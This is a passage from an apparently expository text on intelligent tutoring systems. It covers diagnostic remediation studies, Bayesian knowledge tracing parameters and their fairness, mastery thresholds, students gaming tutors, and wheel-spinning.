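Even a correct diagnosis is useful only if it helps the tutor teach better. PIXIE offered two kinds of remediation, only one of which needs a diagnosis. Suppose a learner goes from 7x = 4 to x = 4. In model-based remediation, PIXIE tells the learner that they divided only one side by 7, explains that they should divide both, and then works through the problem to reach 4/7. In reteaching, it only works through the problem. Something like reteaching is still the usual practice. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) describes educational technology as typically giving every learner the same explanation, whether or not they answered correctly.

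*Diagnosis can Help in Intelligent Tutoring* (Nicolson, 1992) describes a series of studies, published in 1989, in which Sleeman and four colleagues compared two ways of correcting high-school students' algebra errors. Human tutors either identified the type of error and explained why it was wrong, or ignored the type of error and explained the correct procedure. Both groups of students did better than a control group that received no remediation, but neither approach did better than the other. Sleeman and his colleagues concluded that when teaching is mainly about rules and procedures, an ordinary teaching program without diagnosis would work as well as an intelligent tutoring system.

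This result was awkward for a field that had spent more than a decade on diagnosis, and it came from one of the people who had done most of that work. It is less surprising given that both of PIXIE's lessons end with the same worked solution, which includes the step of dividing both sides by 7. A learner who compares that solution with their own work can find the error without further help.

False diagnoses would also reduce any benefit. Suppose a correct diagnosis improves a lesson by an amount b, a false one makes it worse by c, and a proportion p of diagnoses are correct. The average gain is then pb − (1 − p)c. If b equals c, the average gain is 0.4b when 70% of diagnoses are correct, compared with b when all of them are, and it falls to zero at 50%. A small average effect therefore doesn't by itself prove that correct diagnoses are useless, though these figures are only illustrative and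 the human tutors of 1989 may have diagnosed much more accurately.

### Nicolson's reply

Nicolson thought the 1989 conclusion went too far, and had a program, SUMIT, that could test it. SUMIT gave children arithmetic practice and could diagnose up to 20 bugs in each of the four operations. Children entered each sum one step at a time, as they would on paper. If a child adding 37 and 58 typed 8 in the tens column instead of 9, SUMIT inferred that the child had forgotten the carried 1 and displayed a one-line reminder to add it. Nicolson could switch off the diagnosis without changing the rest of the program.

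He divided a class of 9-year-olds into two groups matched on a written subtraction test. Each child had two 30-minute sessions with one version of SUMIT and then took an equivalent written test. The group with diagnosis improved by 0.75 standard deviations and the group without it by 0.30.

The difference in scores was not statistically significant, although it looks large. Only the reduction in bugs differed significantly between the groups. Nicolson counted bugs by assigning every error on the written tests to a category, leaving out simple arithmetic errors. For this analysis he also left out children who had scored 29 or 30 out of 30 on the first test. Both choices are reasonable, since diagnosis can't remove bugs from a child who has none, but they make the result depend on a narrower measure in a smaller part of one class. Nicolson points out that a few children produced most of the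 effect, including one who went from 5 out of 30 to a perfect score, and that practice with SUMIT mattered more than the diagnosis.

The comparison also favored diagnosis more than the one in the algebra studies did. After an error, the group without diagnosis heard a warning tone and saw a message telling them to try again. They could ask for help with the correct method, but the program normally offered it only after three errors on the same sum. The other group received a specific hint after the first error. The SUMIT study therefore compared an immediate hint mostly with a request to try again, while Sleeman and his colleagues compared an explanation of the error with an explanation of the method. A general reminder of how to do the current step might have helped the children as much as the diagnosis did.

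### What would reconcile the two results

Neither Nicolson nor Sleeman's group found a significant advantage for diagnosis in overall test scores, so their results conflict less than their conclusions do. They disagree because of SUMIT's bug counts, and Nicolson suggests four reasons why those might show a benefit that the algebra studies missed.

He argues that his test was more sensitive because a program treats every learner alike, while human tutors vary. This is plausible, although the small class made the test less sensitive. He also argues that SUMIT's diagnoses suited the children's errors, since he had built them from a large collection of earlier users' mistakes. The step-by-step entry probably helped too, because it showed which digit the child was trying to write and so left far fewer possible explanations than a final answer alone would.

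But even this evidence had a flaw like the one behind LMS's phantoms. The most common subtraction bug in Nicolson's collection appeared to occur only on the computer. In 83 − 24, a child first enters a dash to show that 3 − 4 "won't go", and should then reduce the 8 to 7. Many children instead subtracted the 2 from the 8 and entered 6. Nicolson thought they had become confused in the middle of borrowing. The unusual way of entering the sum may have confused them. Correcting such an error makes the program easier to use, but can't improve children's scores on paper if they never make the error there.

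The length of the feedback is a third possible reason. SUMIT's messages were a few words long, whereas the tutors in the algebra studies explained the error at length, which left less time for teaching the method. If length is the reason, the 1989 studies showed that a long diagnosis helps students about as much as the teaching it replaces, and a short one might still be worth adding.

Nicolson's last reason is that diagnosis may help weaker learners more than stronger ones. Stronger learners often make careless slips, and can find the cause themselves once they know that an answer is wrong. Weaker learners may not know what to change, and telling them only to "try again" could even lead them to improvise a faulty repair of the kind that Brown and VanLehn described. The gains in SUMIT did come mainly from children with low scores on the first test. This would reconcile the studies if most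 of the algebra students could already find their own errors, but it is also the explanation most vulnerable to chance, because it depends on a handful of children.

Sleeman and his colleagues limited their conclusion to teaching based on rules and procedures. That limit doesn't explain the difference, because SUMIT also taught rules and procedures. Nicolson designed it to help children learn how to do a sum and left the teacher to explain the reasons.

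A better experiment would give a third group the correct method for the current step immediately after an error, in a message as short as the diagnostic one. If this group improved as much as the group given diagnoses, SUMIT's advantage came from immediate help. If it improved less, the diagnosis itself was useful. The experiment would also need to include enough weak learners to study separately and record how often the diagnoses were right. That record is still important with newer technology, because AI tutors in *MisconceptDialogue* (2026) scored no worse with a deliberately wrong diagnosis than with the correct one.

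Until someone shows that diagnosis helps learners more than prompt reteaching does, there is a fairly strong case for reteaching first and diagnosing only when the same error comes back. Reteaching makes a learner who has only slipped repeat some material. A false diagnosis is worse, because it takes up time with an error the learner never made and leaves the real one uncorrected. A tutor that reteaches mainly needs to know whether the learner has the skill yet, which it can often estimate from right and wrong answers alone.

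## Bayesian knowledge tracing: estimating mastery from right and wrong answers

Bayesian knowledge tracing estimates the probability that a learner has a skill and revises it after every answer. Albert Corbett and John Anderson published the method in the mid-1990s for the Cognitive Tutors, a family of programs from Carnegie Mellon University that taught programming and later school mathematics. About 150 schools were using the mathematics tutors by 2000. More than 500,000 students in American middle and high schools use their commercial successor, MATHia.

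A Cognitive Tutor divides its subject into small rules, such as dividing both sides of ax = b by a, and keeps a separate estimate of the learner's mastery of each one. Learners see these estimates as shaded bars in a "skill meter", with a tick beside each rule they have mastered. In the original design, a learner keeps getting problems from a section until the estimate for each of its rules reaches 0.95.

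### The four parameters and the update formulas

The method needs four probabilities for each rule:

- Initial knowledge (L₀) is the probability that a learner knows the rule before the first problem.
- Learning (T) is the probability that a learner who doesn't know the rule learns it at any one opportunity to use it.
- Slip (S) is the chance of a wrong answer despite knowing the rule.
- Guess (G) is the chance of a right answer without knowing it.

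Designers estimate these numbers from the answers of earlier learners. During a lesson, the tutor starts with L = L₀ and updates L each time the learner has a chance to use the rule. It first works out K, the probability that the learner knew the rule when answering:

After a right answer: K = L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]

After a wrong answer: K = LS / [LS + (1 − L)(1 − G)]

The top line of the first formula is the probability that the learner knew the rule and didn't slip. The bottom line adds the other way to get a right answer, which is to guess. The second formula does the same for wrong answers. The tutor then allows for the chance that the learner has just learned the rule:

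New L = K + (1 − K)T

This last step is the same after a right or wrong answer, because the model assumes that a learner can learn equally well from either. The model also assumes that learners never forget, which is a strong assumption, since some learners in the Melbourne decimal study tested as expert once but not later.

### A worked example

Suppose L₀ is 0.3, T is 0.1, S is 0.1 and G is 0.2. After one right answer, K = 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14) = 0.659. The learning step adds a tenth of the remaining 0.341, so the new estimate is 0.69. The table shows the estimates after two more right answers, and the same calculation with a guess rate of 0.3.

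| Right answers so far | Estimate if G = 0.2 | Estimate if G = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.946 |

With a mastery threshold of 0.95, a learner with three right answers moves on if the designers set the guess rate at 0.2, but gets more practice if they set it at 0.3. Before the learning step, each right answer multiplies the odds that the learner knows the rule by (1 − S)/G, which is 4.5 at the lower guess rate and 3 at the higher one. The difference has little effect on the learner here, since a fourth right answer would raise the lower estimate from 0.946 to 0.98.

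A wrong answer has a larger effect. If the learner in the first case gets the third question wrong, the estimate falls from 0.92 to 0.63, and the learner needs two more right answers to pass the threshold. The order of the answers matters too. A wrong answer followed by two right ones gives 0.83, because the learner may have learned the rule after the mistake.

### Whether the data can determine the parameters

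Designers can't observe how often learners guess, so they must infer it along with the other parameters. Beck and Chang (2007), in *Identifiability*, argued that the data can't determine which values are right. They gave three sets of parameters that predict almost the same performance but imply very different estimates of what learners know. All three have a learning rate of 0.1 and a slip rate of 0.05. The last four columns below follow from the formulas.

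| Initial knowledge | Guess | Right on question 1 | Right on question 10 | Know the skill by question 10 | Right answers in a row to reach 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 0.00 | 53% | 79% | 83% | 1 |
| 0.36 | 0.30 | 53% | 79% | 75% | 3 |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 53% | 79% | 62% | 8 |

A tutor with the first set of parameters would let a learner move on after one right answer, while a tutor with the third would require eight. To address this, Beck and Chang steered the fitting towards values that seemed plausible beforehand.

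Van de Sande (2013), in *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model*, explained where the ambiguity comes from. Averaged over many learners, the expected share of right answers after j opportunities is 1 − S − A(1 − T)ʲ, where A = (1 − S − G)(1 − L₀). Initial knowledge and guessing affect this curve only through A, so a higher value of one can offset a lower value of the other. A is about 0.42 in every row of the table.

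Besides averages, a tutor's records show which learners gave which answers, and that is enough to tell the three rows apart. Among learners who get the first question right, the first set of parameters predicts that 95% will also get the second one right, the second set predicts 74%, and the third predicts 58%. A right answer proves that the learner has the skill if nobody guesses, but it is weak evidence if half of those without the skill guess correctly.

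Doroudi and Brunskill (2017) concluded in *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* that Beck and Chang had misdescribed the problem. They used an existing mathematical result to show that, under mild conditions, only one set of parameters fits the full pattern of answers. A unique fit requires at least three answers per learner. Two answers give four possible patterns, whose shares must add up to 100%, so they supply only three independent numbers for estimating four parameters.

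An average learning curve or very short records are therefore not enough to distinguish guessing from initial knowledge. Longer records resolve the ambiguity if there are enough of them, but many designers don't have enough. In *Degree of Error in Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Estimates*, Slater and Baker simulated learners with known parameters and then tried to recover those parameters from the answers. With 25 learners answering three questions each, the estimated guess rate fell to zero in 42% of trials, although the true rate was never zero. With 500 learners answering ten questions each, this still happened in 6% of trials. They recommend at least 250 learners and six questions per skill to avoid such extreme estimates.

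The search for the best parameters can fail even with good data. The usual algorithm starts from a random guess and improves it in small steps, so it may stop at a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall. Shchepakin, Sankaranarayanan and Zimmaro (2024) list this among their reasons for restricting the search in *Parametric Constraints for Bayesian Knowledge Tracing from First Principles*. *StanBKT* (2026) is more recent work on estimation.

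### Parameters that contradict their names

Even the best-fitting parameters can be nonsensical. If the guess rate is 0.6 and the slip rate is 0.5, the model predicts that learners without the skill will answer correctly more often than learners with it, so a right answer lowers the tutor's estimate of mastery. Baker, Corbett and Aleven called such models "empirically degenerate" in 2008. Van de Sande showed that the estimate moves in the wrong direction whenever the guess and slip rates add up to more than 1. Baker and his colleagues wanted a stricter limit of 0.5 on each rate, and they also tried using the context of each answer to estimate the chance that it was a guess or slip. Slater and Baker report that models using these estimates predicted answers better in some datasets and worse in others.

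Shchepakin and colleagues derived a further constraint from the principle that a wrong answer should never raise the estimate. The learning step can cause such a rise. In the worked example, if initial knowledge were 0.05 instead of 0.3, a wrong first answer would raise the estimate to 0.11. To prevent this, initial knowledge has to exceed (1 − G)T / (1 − S − G), which is 0.114 in the example. Designers may not always want this constraint, because when almost nobody knows a skill at the start, a learner who has just seen the feedback on a wrong answer may well be more likely to know it than before.

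Constraints also can't remove the cause that Doroudi and Brunskill identified, that people may not learn in the way the model assumes. Bayesian knowledge tracing treats learning as a jump from not having a skill to having it. In *Fairer but Not Fair Enough* (Doroudi and Brunskill, 2019), they fitted the model to simulated learners who improved gradually. For a group of slow learners, the fitted slip rate was 0.45. The fitted parameters satisfy all the constraints above, including the limit of 0.5, but a learner who gets a skill wrong 45% of the time hasn't mastered it. The model has no state for partial knowledge, so it treats a learner who half knows a skill as one who has mastered it but often slips.

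### How often practice stops too early or too late

If the parameters are right and the tutor stops at an estimate of exactly 0.95, one learner in 20 will move on without the skill. The actual rate is usually lower because the last right answer tends to raise the estimate above 0.95. In simulations with the correct parameters, Doroudi and Brunskill found that 2% of fast learners and 3% of slow learners moved on without the skill. Fast learners who had learned the skill answered an average of 3.3 unnecessary questions before the tutor moved them on, and slow learners answered 5.6. A higher threshold would let fewer learners move on too early but make the rest practise for longer.

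Slater and Baker compared when simulated learners acquired a skill with when the model detected it, after subtracting the delay that any such model needs to gather evidence. Even with the true parameters, the remaining timing error had a standard deviation of 1.4 questions. Changing one parameter at a time usually left the standard deviation below two questions, but setting the guess rate at 0.01 instead of 0.10 raised it to 2.9. Poor parameter estimates therefore often harm mastery decisions less than the three rows in Beck and Chang's example suggest. The exception is an estimated guess rate near zero, which is also the error that small samples most often produce.

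Simulated learners follow the model's rules, so these error rates are probably too low for real learners. Corbett and colleagues describe a study in which 25 college students worked through five sections of the Lisp programming tutor until they had mastered every rule. The model predicted average scores of 94%, 89% and 86% on three tests, but the students scored 88%, 81% and 81%. Follow-up studies found no sign that forgetting or low motivation explained the gap. Corbett and colleagues think that some students had learned rules that worked only inside the tutor, such as choosing an operator because it was still unticked on the skill meter. Students who knew fewer of the underlying facts fell further short of the predictions, which fits this explanation.

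The extra practice seemed to help. In the group that continued to mastery, 56% of students scored at least 90% on the tests, compared with 24% of a group that did only the 38 required problems. But the mastery group did 29 more problems on average, so the study doesn't show that problems chosen by knowledge tracing work better than a fixed set of the same length.

### What one set of parameters does to slower learners

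Corbett and Anderson noticed from the beginning that parameters fitted to a whole class would be wrong for many students. Below-average students got more practice than others but still too little, and above-average students got too much. The original tutors adjusted each student's parameters based on how many errors the student made on the required problems. This improved the predictions, but weaker students still tended to score lower on tests after the model had estimated that nearly everyone had mastered the material.

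To measure the problem, Doroudi and Brunskill simulated two groups of learners who began without a skill and differed only in how fast they learned it. Slow learners had a 5% chance of learning it at each question, and fast learners had 30%. Both groups had guess and slip rates of 20%. The table compares ways of deciding when to stop. "Extra questions" are those answered after the learner had learned the skill.

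| Stopping rule | Slow learners who stop without the skill | Fast learners who stop without the skill | Extra questions, slow | Extra questions, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One set of parameters for everyone | 5.5% | 0.3% | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Correct parameters for each group | 3.0% | 2.0% | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Three right answers in a row | 10.3% | 0.9% | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Five right answers in a row | 0.4% | 0.02% | 9.9 | 9.8 |

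Slow learners are more likely to move on without having learned a skill. They need 20 questions on average to learn it, compared with about three for fast learners, so they have many more chances to guess several answers correctly in a row. The difference is small for one skill but adds up over a course. At these rates, a slow learner who moved on from 20 skills would not have learned 1.1 of them on average, compared with 0.06 for a fast learner.

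Knowledge tracing was still much fairer than giving everyone the same amount of practice. A tutor using a fixed number of questions would have had to give learners about 46 unnecessary questions each to make the gap between the groups as small as knowledge tracing did.

Fitting separate parameters to each group helped only because the simulated learners followed the model. Doroudi and Brunskill also simulated learners who improved gradually. When the tutor declared mastery, the slow learners had a 49% chance of answering the next question correctly, and the fast learners had a 60% chance. Separate parameters left the gap at 11 percentage points. The fitted slip rates were above 0.4, so the tutor treated many wrong answers as slips by learners who had the skill.

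A different model, which assumes gradual improvement and estimates each learner's progress individually, brought both groups to about 96%. That was an easy test, since the model matched how these learners were programmed to learn. With learners who acquired the skill all at once, almost everyone still learned it, but slow learners answered an average of 19 extra questions.

### Starting knowledge and learning rate

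In these simulations, fast learners are six times as likely as slow ones to learn a skill at each question. Real learners may differ much less. In 2023, Koedinger and colleagues reported an "astonishing regularity" in learning rates across 27 datasets, covering nearly 7,000 learners in subjects from mathematics to languages. In their model, the log odds of a right answer rise linearly with practice, and each learner has their own starting level and slope.

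*Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (Lee, Klotz and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a learner at the 25th percentile of starting knowledge would need about 13 practice opportunities to reach 80% accuracy on a typical skill, while one at the 75th percentile would need about 4. For learners at the 25th and 75th percentiles of learning rate, the figures are about 8 and 7.

Two larger studies found the same pattern. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali's *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"* used data from over 15,000 MATHia students on six topics. *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale* (2026) covered 7,161 students. The middle half of them differed by up to 15.32 percentage points in starting knowledge but by only up to 0.26 points in learning rate.

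The effect of a difference in learning rate adds up with each attempt, so even a small one can eventually matter as much as a larger difference in starting knowledge. In Simpson and colleagues' data on parts of quadrilaterals, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles was 0.75 log odds in starting knowledge and 0.12 per attempt in learning rate. The difference in learning rate would make up for the difference in starting knowledge after six or seven attempts. For the area of composite figures, that would take about 190 attempts. Learning rates may be nearly uniform for some topics but vary enough to matter quite a lot for others.

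Lee and colleagues raise the more serious objection that the estimate depends on which attempts the researchers include. Tutors that use a mastery threshold stop giving a skill to learners who do well, so long practice records come disproportionately from struggling learners. Learning curves also tend to flatten, so a straight line fitted to 100 attempts will be shallower than one fitted to the first ten. When Lee and colleagues refitted the model to 26 of the original datasets using only the first ten attempts at each skill, the spread in starting knowledge hardly changed, but the spread in learning rates grew by a median of 118%.

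The original spread in learning rates was typically 0.018 log odds per attempt. A spread 118% larger would add up to about 0.4 log odds over ten attempts, roughly half the typical spread in starting knowledge. This rough calculation suggests that students differ more in starting knowledge than in learning rate, but that their learning rates differ by more than the 2023 result implies.

If so, the sixfold difference in the fairness simulations probably exaggerates the harm to slow learners. Some unfairness would remain even if everyone learned at the same speed, because only a learner who lacks a skill can move on without it, and learners who start with more gaps face that risk more often.

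### Mastery decisions in classrooms

Learners can also differ in skills outside the subject, such as reading ability in a math course. In *Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing for Math Learners of Different Reading Ability*, Stinar, Lee and colleagues divided 8,549 MATHia students into the quarter with the weakest estimated reading ability and the rest. In the 2021–2022 school year, the weaker readers had a mastery rate of 68.7% on first answers, and the others had 77.6%. The model predicted 70.8% and 75.2%, slightly overestimating the weaker readers and underestimating the others, as Corbett and Anderson had warned could happen.

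The gap varied widely between skills. On one skill involving exponents, the model's predicted mastery rate was 26 percentage points lower for weaker readers. That gap may be accurate, since the weaker readers may have known less about exponents. But they may also have misread the questions, and a model with no estimate of reading ability would count that as not knowing the math. A standard statistical correction, which gives some students' data more weight during fitting, made almost no difference. Stinar and colleagues suggest adding reading as a separate skill on the steps that need it.

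In many classrooms, the estimate doesn't decide when learners move on. The high schools that Corbett and colleagues studied had only about 25 to 45 hours a year for the tutor, so the designers set a maximum number of problems per section. At one Pittsburgh school, an average of 18% of students mastered every skill in a section. The others moved on when they reached the maximum.

Teachers can also override the tutor. *Mastery Learning in Practice* (Israni, Sales and Pane, 2018) examined records from 18 high schools in a large randomised trial of the algebra tutor. Students often left sections without mastering them, sometimes because a teacher moved them ahead. This probably lowered their test scores, although the effect varied greatly between classrooms and the researchers could not randomise who moved on early. Yet departures from the mastery rule were more common in the trial's second year,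 when the tutor raised high-school scores by about a fifth of a standard deviation, than in the first, when it had no significant benefit. Schools changed other things between the years, so this isn't evidence against mastery learning, but it makes it hard to credit the mastery rule with the tutor's success.

A mastery threshold that suits one model may not suit another. Meng, Zhang and Lin (2026), in *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models*, applied the same thresholds to six models using records from four educational platforms. On one set of American mathematics records, a threshold of 0.80 would have let learners advance in 88.9% of cases under Bayesian knowledge tracing and 11.3% under a neural network that predicts the next answer. Bayesian knowledge tracing estimates the probability that a learner has a skill, while the network estimates the probability that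 the next answer will be correct. A learner who certainly has a skill but slips 20% of the time has only an 80% chance of answering correctly. A designer who switches between these models but keeps the old threshold would unintentionally change which learners advance.

Meng and colleagues also found that raising the threshold for Bayesian knowledge tracing from 0.50 to 0.80 barely changed how well learners did afterwards. This is weaker evidence about the method than it seems, because their version predicted answers poorly. It scored between 0.51 and 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, whereas Stinar and colleagues' models for MATHia scored about 0.70. A poor estimate will not separate ready learners from unready ones at any threshold. Across the models, stricter thresholds didn't reliably narrow the performance gap between stronger and weaker students, and in the most unequal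 case the stronger students advanced 3.26 times as often.

Experiments that change the mastery rule for real learners are more informative, and two of them seem to disagree. Meng and colleagues cite a 2025 randomised study of the ALEKS tutoring system in which a stricter rule modestly improved how much students retained, though the effect varied between subjects and students. Stinar and colleagues cite a study by Prihar and others in which students learned significantly more under a lower threshold because they had time for more topics. Both results make sense if practice time is limited, since a stricter rule makes each skill more secure but leaves less time to learn others. The best threshold therefore depends on how many hours a class has and how much later topics rely on earlier ones.

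Tutors could ease this trade-off by wasting less practice time. A problem chosen to practise one new skill often includes several steps that the learner has already mastered. *Optimizing Mastery Learning by Fast-Forwarding Over-Practice Steps* (2025) proposes that the tutor complete mastered steps itself under some conditions. The learner then reaches the useful practice sooner, but if the tutor has overestimated the learner's mastery, it removes both the practice the learner needed and the answers that would have revealed the mistake.

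## Learners who guess, overuse hints or stay stuck

Knowledge tracing treats every answer as a genuine attempt to solve the problem. But a learner who wants to finish quickly may type 1, 2, 3, 4 until the tutor accepts a number, or click through the hints until the last one gives the answer. Researchers call this gaming the system. *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (Baker, Corbett and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes it from cheating because the learner exploits the tutor's help without breaking its rules.

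### How common gaming is and how it relates to learning

Baker and his colleagues observed 70 learners, aged about 12 to 14, during a two-period Cognitive Tutor lesson on scatterplots. They watched each learner for 20 seconds at a time, in a fixed order, while pretending to look at someone else. Learners spent about 3% of the time gaming the system and 11% on off-topic conversation, but 24% of them gamed at least once. *Why students engage in gaming the system behavior in interactive learning environments* reports that the share of learners who game is 10–40% across the tutoring systems studied.

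Learners who gamed more tended to score lower on a test after the lesson. The correlation was −0.38, about as strong as the correlation between prior knowledge and the test score (0.32). Off-topic conversation had a weaker correlation with the score, −0.19, which could be due to chance. The eight learners who gamed most went from 8% before the lesson to 44% after it. Another 24 learners started about as low, at 7%, but observers never saw them game, and they reached 68%.

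That difference is large, but with only eight heavy gamers it is not statistically significant. The label "heavy gamer" is also unreliable. Observers checked each learner about eight times and recorded gaming in 3% of all 563 observations, or about 17. Since 17 learners gamed, the observers probably caught most of them only once.

Baker and colleagues suggest two explanations for gaming. Heavy gamers may care more about getting through the lesson than about learning from it, or they may game on the steps they find hardest and so miss the practice they need most. Boredom doesn't seem to explain gaming, since the heavy gamers chatted and daydreamed about as much as everyone else.

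### What gaming does to a mastery estimate

Most student models count an answer as correct only if the learner gives it on the first attempt without hints, as Gong (2014) explains in *Student Modeling in Intelligent Tutoring Systems*. A learner who takes every answer from the hints therefore gets the same estimate as one who answers everything wrong. In the earlier worked example with the lower guess rate, that estimate would fall from 0.30 to about 0.11 and stay there. This is reasonable for a learner who lacks the skill, but a learner who has it and is in a hurry would get the same estimate and be assigned more practice, which they were trying to avoid.

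Gaming can also make the estimate too high. Baker and his colleagues point out that a tutor eventually runs out of problems and repeats old ones. If our learner remembers the answers to three repeated problems, the estimate rises from 0.11 to 0.951, just over the usual mastery threshold.

### Detecting gaming from the tutor's records

A tutor can't rely on classroom observers. *Detecting When Students Game The System, Across Tutor Subjects and Classroom Cohorts* (Baker, Corbett and colleagues, 2005) describes a program trained to find gaming in the tutor's own records instead. The program had more than two dozen pieces of information about each action, such as how long it took and how often the learner had already made errors on that skill. It estimated which actions were gaming and added these up for each learner. The researchers compared the totals with what they had seen in class.

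Some learners gamed but still learned, so the program looked for those who gamed and learned little. Given one of them and one learner who never gamed, it correctly identified the one who gamed 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did so 76% of the time for learners from the following year. But a version that scored 92% on the scatterplot lesson scored only 55% on a geometry lesson, although observers had noticed no difference in how learners gamed the two.

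*Item Response Theory-Based Gaming Detection* reports a similar failure: the gaming an established detector found in an algebra tutor had no association with learning. The paper instead measures how far a learner departs from what is normal in the same context, so fast clicking counts for little on a step where nearly everyone clicks fast. *Knowledge or Gaming?* estimates gaming and knowledge together, so a run of rapid attempts need not lower the estimate of what the learner knows.

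Designers have also tried to prevent gaming by adding a delay between hints or removing the final hint that gives the answer. These changes affect every learner, including the many who use hints well. Responding only to learners who game seems better, but the response has to make honest work more attractive. Baker and colleagues warn that learners will otherwise learn to game the detector.

### WEST: players with a different goal

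A learner who games the system usually wants to finish. Learners can also have goals that the designers never intended, and an early program called WEST had a way to discover them. *An investigation of computer coaching for informal learning activities* (Burton and Brown, 1979) describes WEST, which coached children playing *How the West Was Won*, an arithmetic game on a 70-space board. On each turn, a player combines three numbers into an expression and moves by its value. Landing on a town or a shortcut takes the player further ahead, and landing on the opponent usually sends the opponent back two towns.

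Burton and Brown describe a player on space 38, with the opponent on 39, who gets the numbers 2, 1 and 2. The player chooses 2 + 1 × 2 and moves four spaces. Moving one space would have bumped the opponent, moving two would have reached a town, and (2 + 1) × 2 = 6 would have reached a shortcut. The player may not know how to use parentheses, or may have forgotten about shortcuts, and one move isn't enough evidence to tell which.

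WEST counted how often the player used each skill and how often the player failed to use it when the program's simulated expert found a better move that required it. The comparison with the expert is necessary because a player who never subtracts may never have needed to.

A player who often misses chances to use a skill and rarely uses it probably lacks it. Sometimes, though, players had high counts of both misses and uses. VanLehn explains that these players didn't care about winning and just wanted to bump their opponent as often as possible. Such a player might subtract whenever it led to a bump, but not when it led to a town. A player who couldn't subtract would not have a high count of uses.

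WEST treated two high counts as a sign that it had assumed the wrong goal for the player. It then reanalysed the whole game under each of the other goals on its list. If one of them reduced the mismatch, WEST adopted it. This helped WEST avoid giving players advice about skills they already had, which Burton and Brown expected them to ignore or resent.

WEST's list of goals, like a bug library, is limited to what its designers thought of. The warning sign also works only if the player's real goal sometimes requires the skill. A player who could bump opponents without ever using parentheses would have a high missed count and a used count of zero, just like a player who didn't understand parentheses. There is a theorem that behaviour can't separate goals from competence without further assumptions, and WEST's list of goals is one such assumption.

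### Wheel-spinning

Other learners want to master the skill but don't. Knowledge tracing doesn't account for them, because it assumes every attempt brings the same chance of learning. A tutor that gives problems until the learner reaches mastery may therefore never stop. Gong and Joseph Beck named this wheel-spinning, after a car stuck in mud.

They count a skill as mastered when the learner gets three problems in a row right without help. A learner who hasn't done this within 10 problems in ASSISTments, an online mathematics tutor, or within 15 in the Cognitive Tutor for algebra, is wheel-spinning on that skill. Gong chose these limits because the share of learners reaching mastery rose little beyond them. Three in a row is a fairly easy standard, although Wang (2016), in *Student Modeling from Different Aspects*, cites evidence that it matches a threshold of 0.95 when guesses and slips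 are rare.

The rates are uncertain because many learners stopped practising a skill before mastering it or reaching the limit. Gong calculated one rate assuming that all of these learners would have mastered the skill, and another assuming that none would. The middle estimate comes from a statistical model. Each learner counts once for each skill they practised.

| | ASSISTments, 2010–11 | Cognitive Tutor, 2005–06 |
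|---|---|---|
| Stopped before the outcome was clear | 38% | 32% |
| Wheel-spinning, lowest estimate | 8% | 8% |
| Wheel-spinning, model's estimate | 18% | 25% |
| Wheel-spinning, highest estimate | 45% | 35% |
| Practice time spent wheel-spinning, lowest estimate | 18% | 27% |

Gong also calculates that a learner who hasn't mastered a skill after 10 problems in ASSISTments has only a 9% chance of mastering it in the next 20. This is much too pessimistic, because it includes learners who had already stopped. Out of every 100 cases, 45 had not reached mastery after 10 problems, but in 38 of those the learner had stopped practising. About 7 continued, and about 4 of them reached mastery. The figures are rounded, and learners who persist may be more able than those who stop, but a limit of 10 problems evidently catches many learners who are slow rather than stuck.

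The Cognitive Tutor figures are more worrying. Wheel-spinning learners did an average of 26 problems on the skill and got about 8 right, so bad luck alone doesn't explain their failure to get three in a row. They also spent 40 seconds on each problem, compared with 29 for learners who reached mastery.

Most of these learners were not gaming either. Gong looked for very fast answers and repeated use of the final hint in ASSISTments, and found gaming in only about 11% of the problems that learners did while wheel-spinning. Gaming was still much more common on those problems than on skills that learners mastered. Learners who mastered some skills and got stuck on others also gamed more on the skills where they got stuck. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average gaming score was 0.10 on those skills and 0.02 on the ones they mastered. So gaming may depend more on the skill than on the learner's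 character.

Gong does not establish whether wheel-spinning causes gaming or gaming causes wheel-spinning. Rodrigo and Beck (2014), in *Understanding Wheel Spinning in the Context of Affective Factors*, studied 116 students in the Philippines and concluded that confusion, but not boredom, causes wheel-spinning, which in turn causes gaming. They inferred this from observed behaviour, which is weaker evidence than an experiment. If they are right, a tutor that only punishes gaming would not address the underlying confusion.

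### How early a tutor can predict it

Gong trained a model to predict wheel-spinning from a learner's correct answers, hint use and speed, the skill being learned, and the number of problems so far. It classified about 85% of cases correctly, but a model that used only the number of problems did nearly as well, because most learners reach mastery. The number of stuck learners Gong's model found in time to help them would be a more useful measure.

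By the third problem, the detector identified about 20% of the eventual wheel-spinners in ASSISTments and 13% in the Cognitive Tutor. By the seventh problem in ASSISTments and the tenth in the Cognitive Tutor, it identified roughly 70% of them, and roughly 70% of its warnings were correct. Part of this improvement comes from the definition of wheel-spinning, because learners who master a skill drop out of the data and the share who are stuck grows. Even so, the warnings come several problems before the limit.

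One group of early warnings came mostly from a single skill that most learners failed to master. In the Cognitive Tutor, about 90% of the warnings on the first problem were correct, and 79% of them involved that skill. The model needed almost no information about the learner to make these predictions. When nearly everyone gets stuck in the same place, the designers should fix the lesson.

### When more practice is the wrong response

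If only some learners get stuck, a missing earlier skill is a likely reason. ASSISTments' *Persistence is not Always Productive* warns that a learner without the necessary concepts may repeat the same mistake until it becomes a habit. A tutor could test the earlier skills, teach whichever one is missing, and tell a teacher if that fails. Global Learning Council's *Wheel Spinning* also calls for designers to build in a fallback. It adds that records from stuck learners can make the average learning rate look too low, which would give everyone else unnecessary practice.

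There is less evidence about which fallback works. Rodrigo and Beck tested Scooter the Tutor, a program designed to discourage gaming, and found no effect on wheel-spinning.

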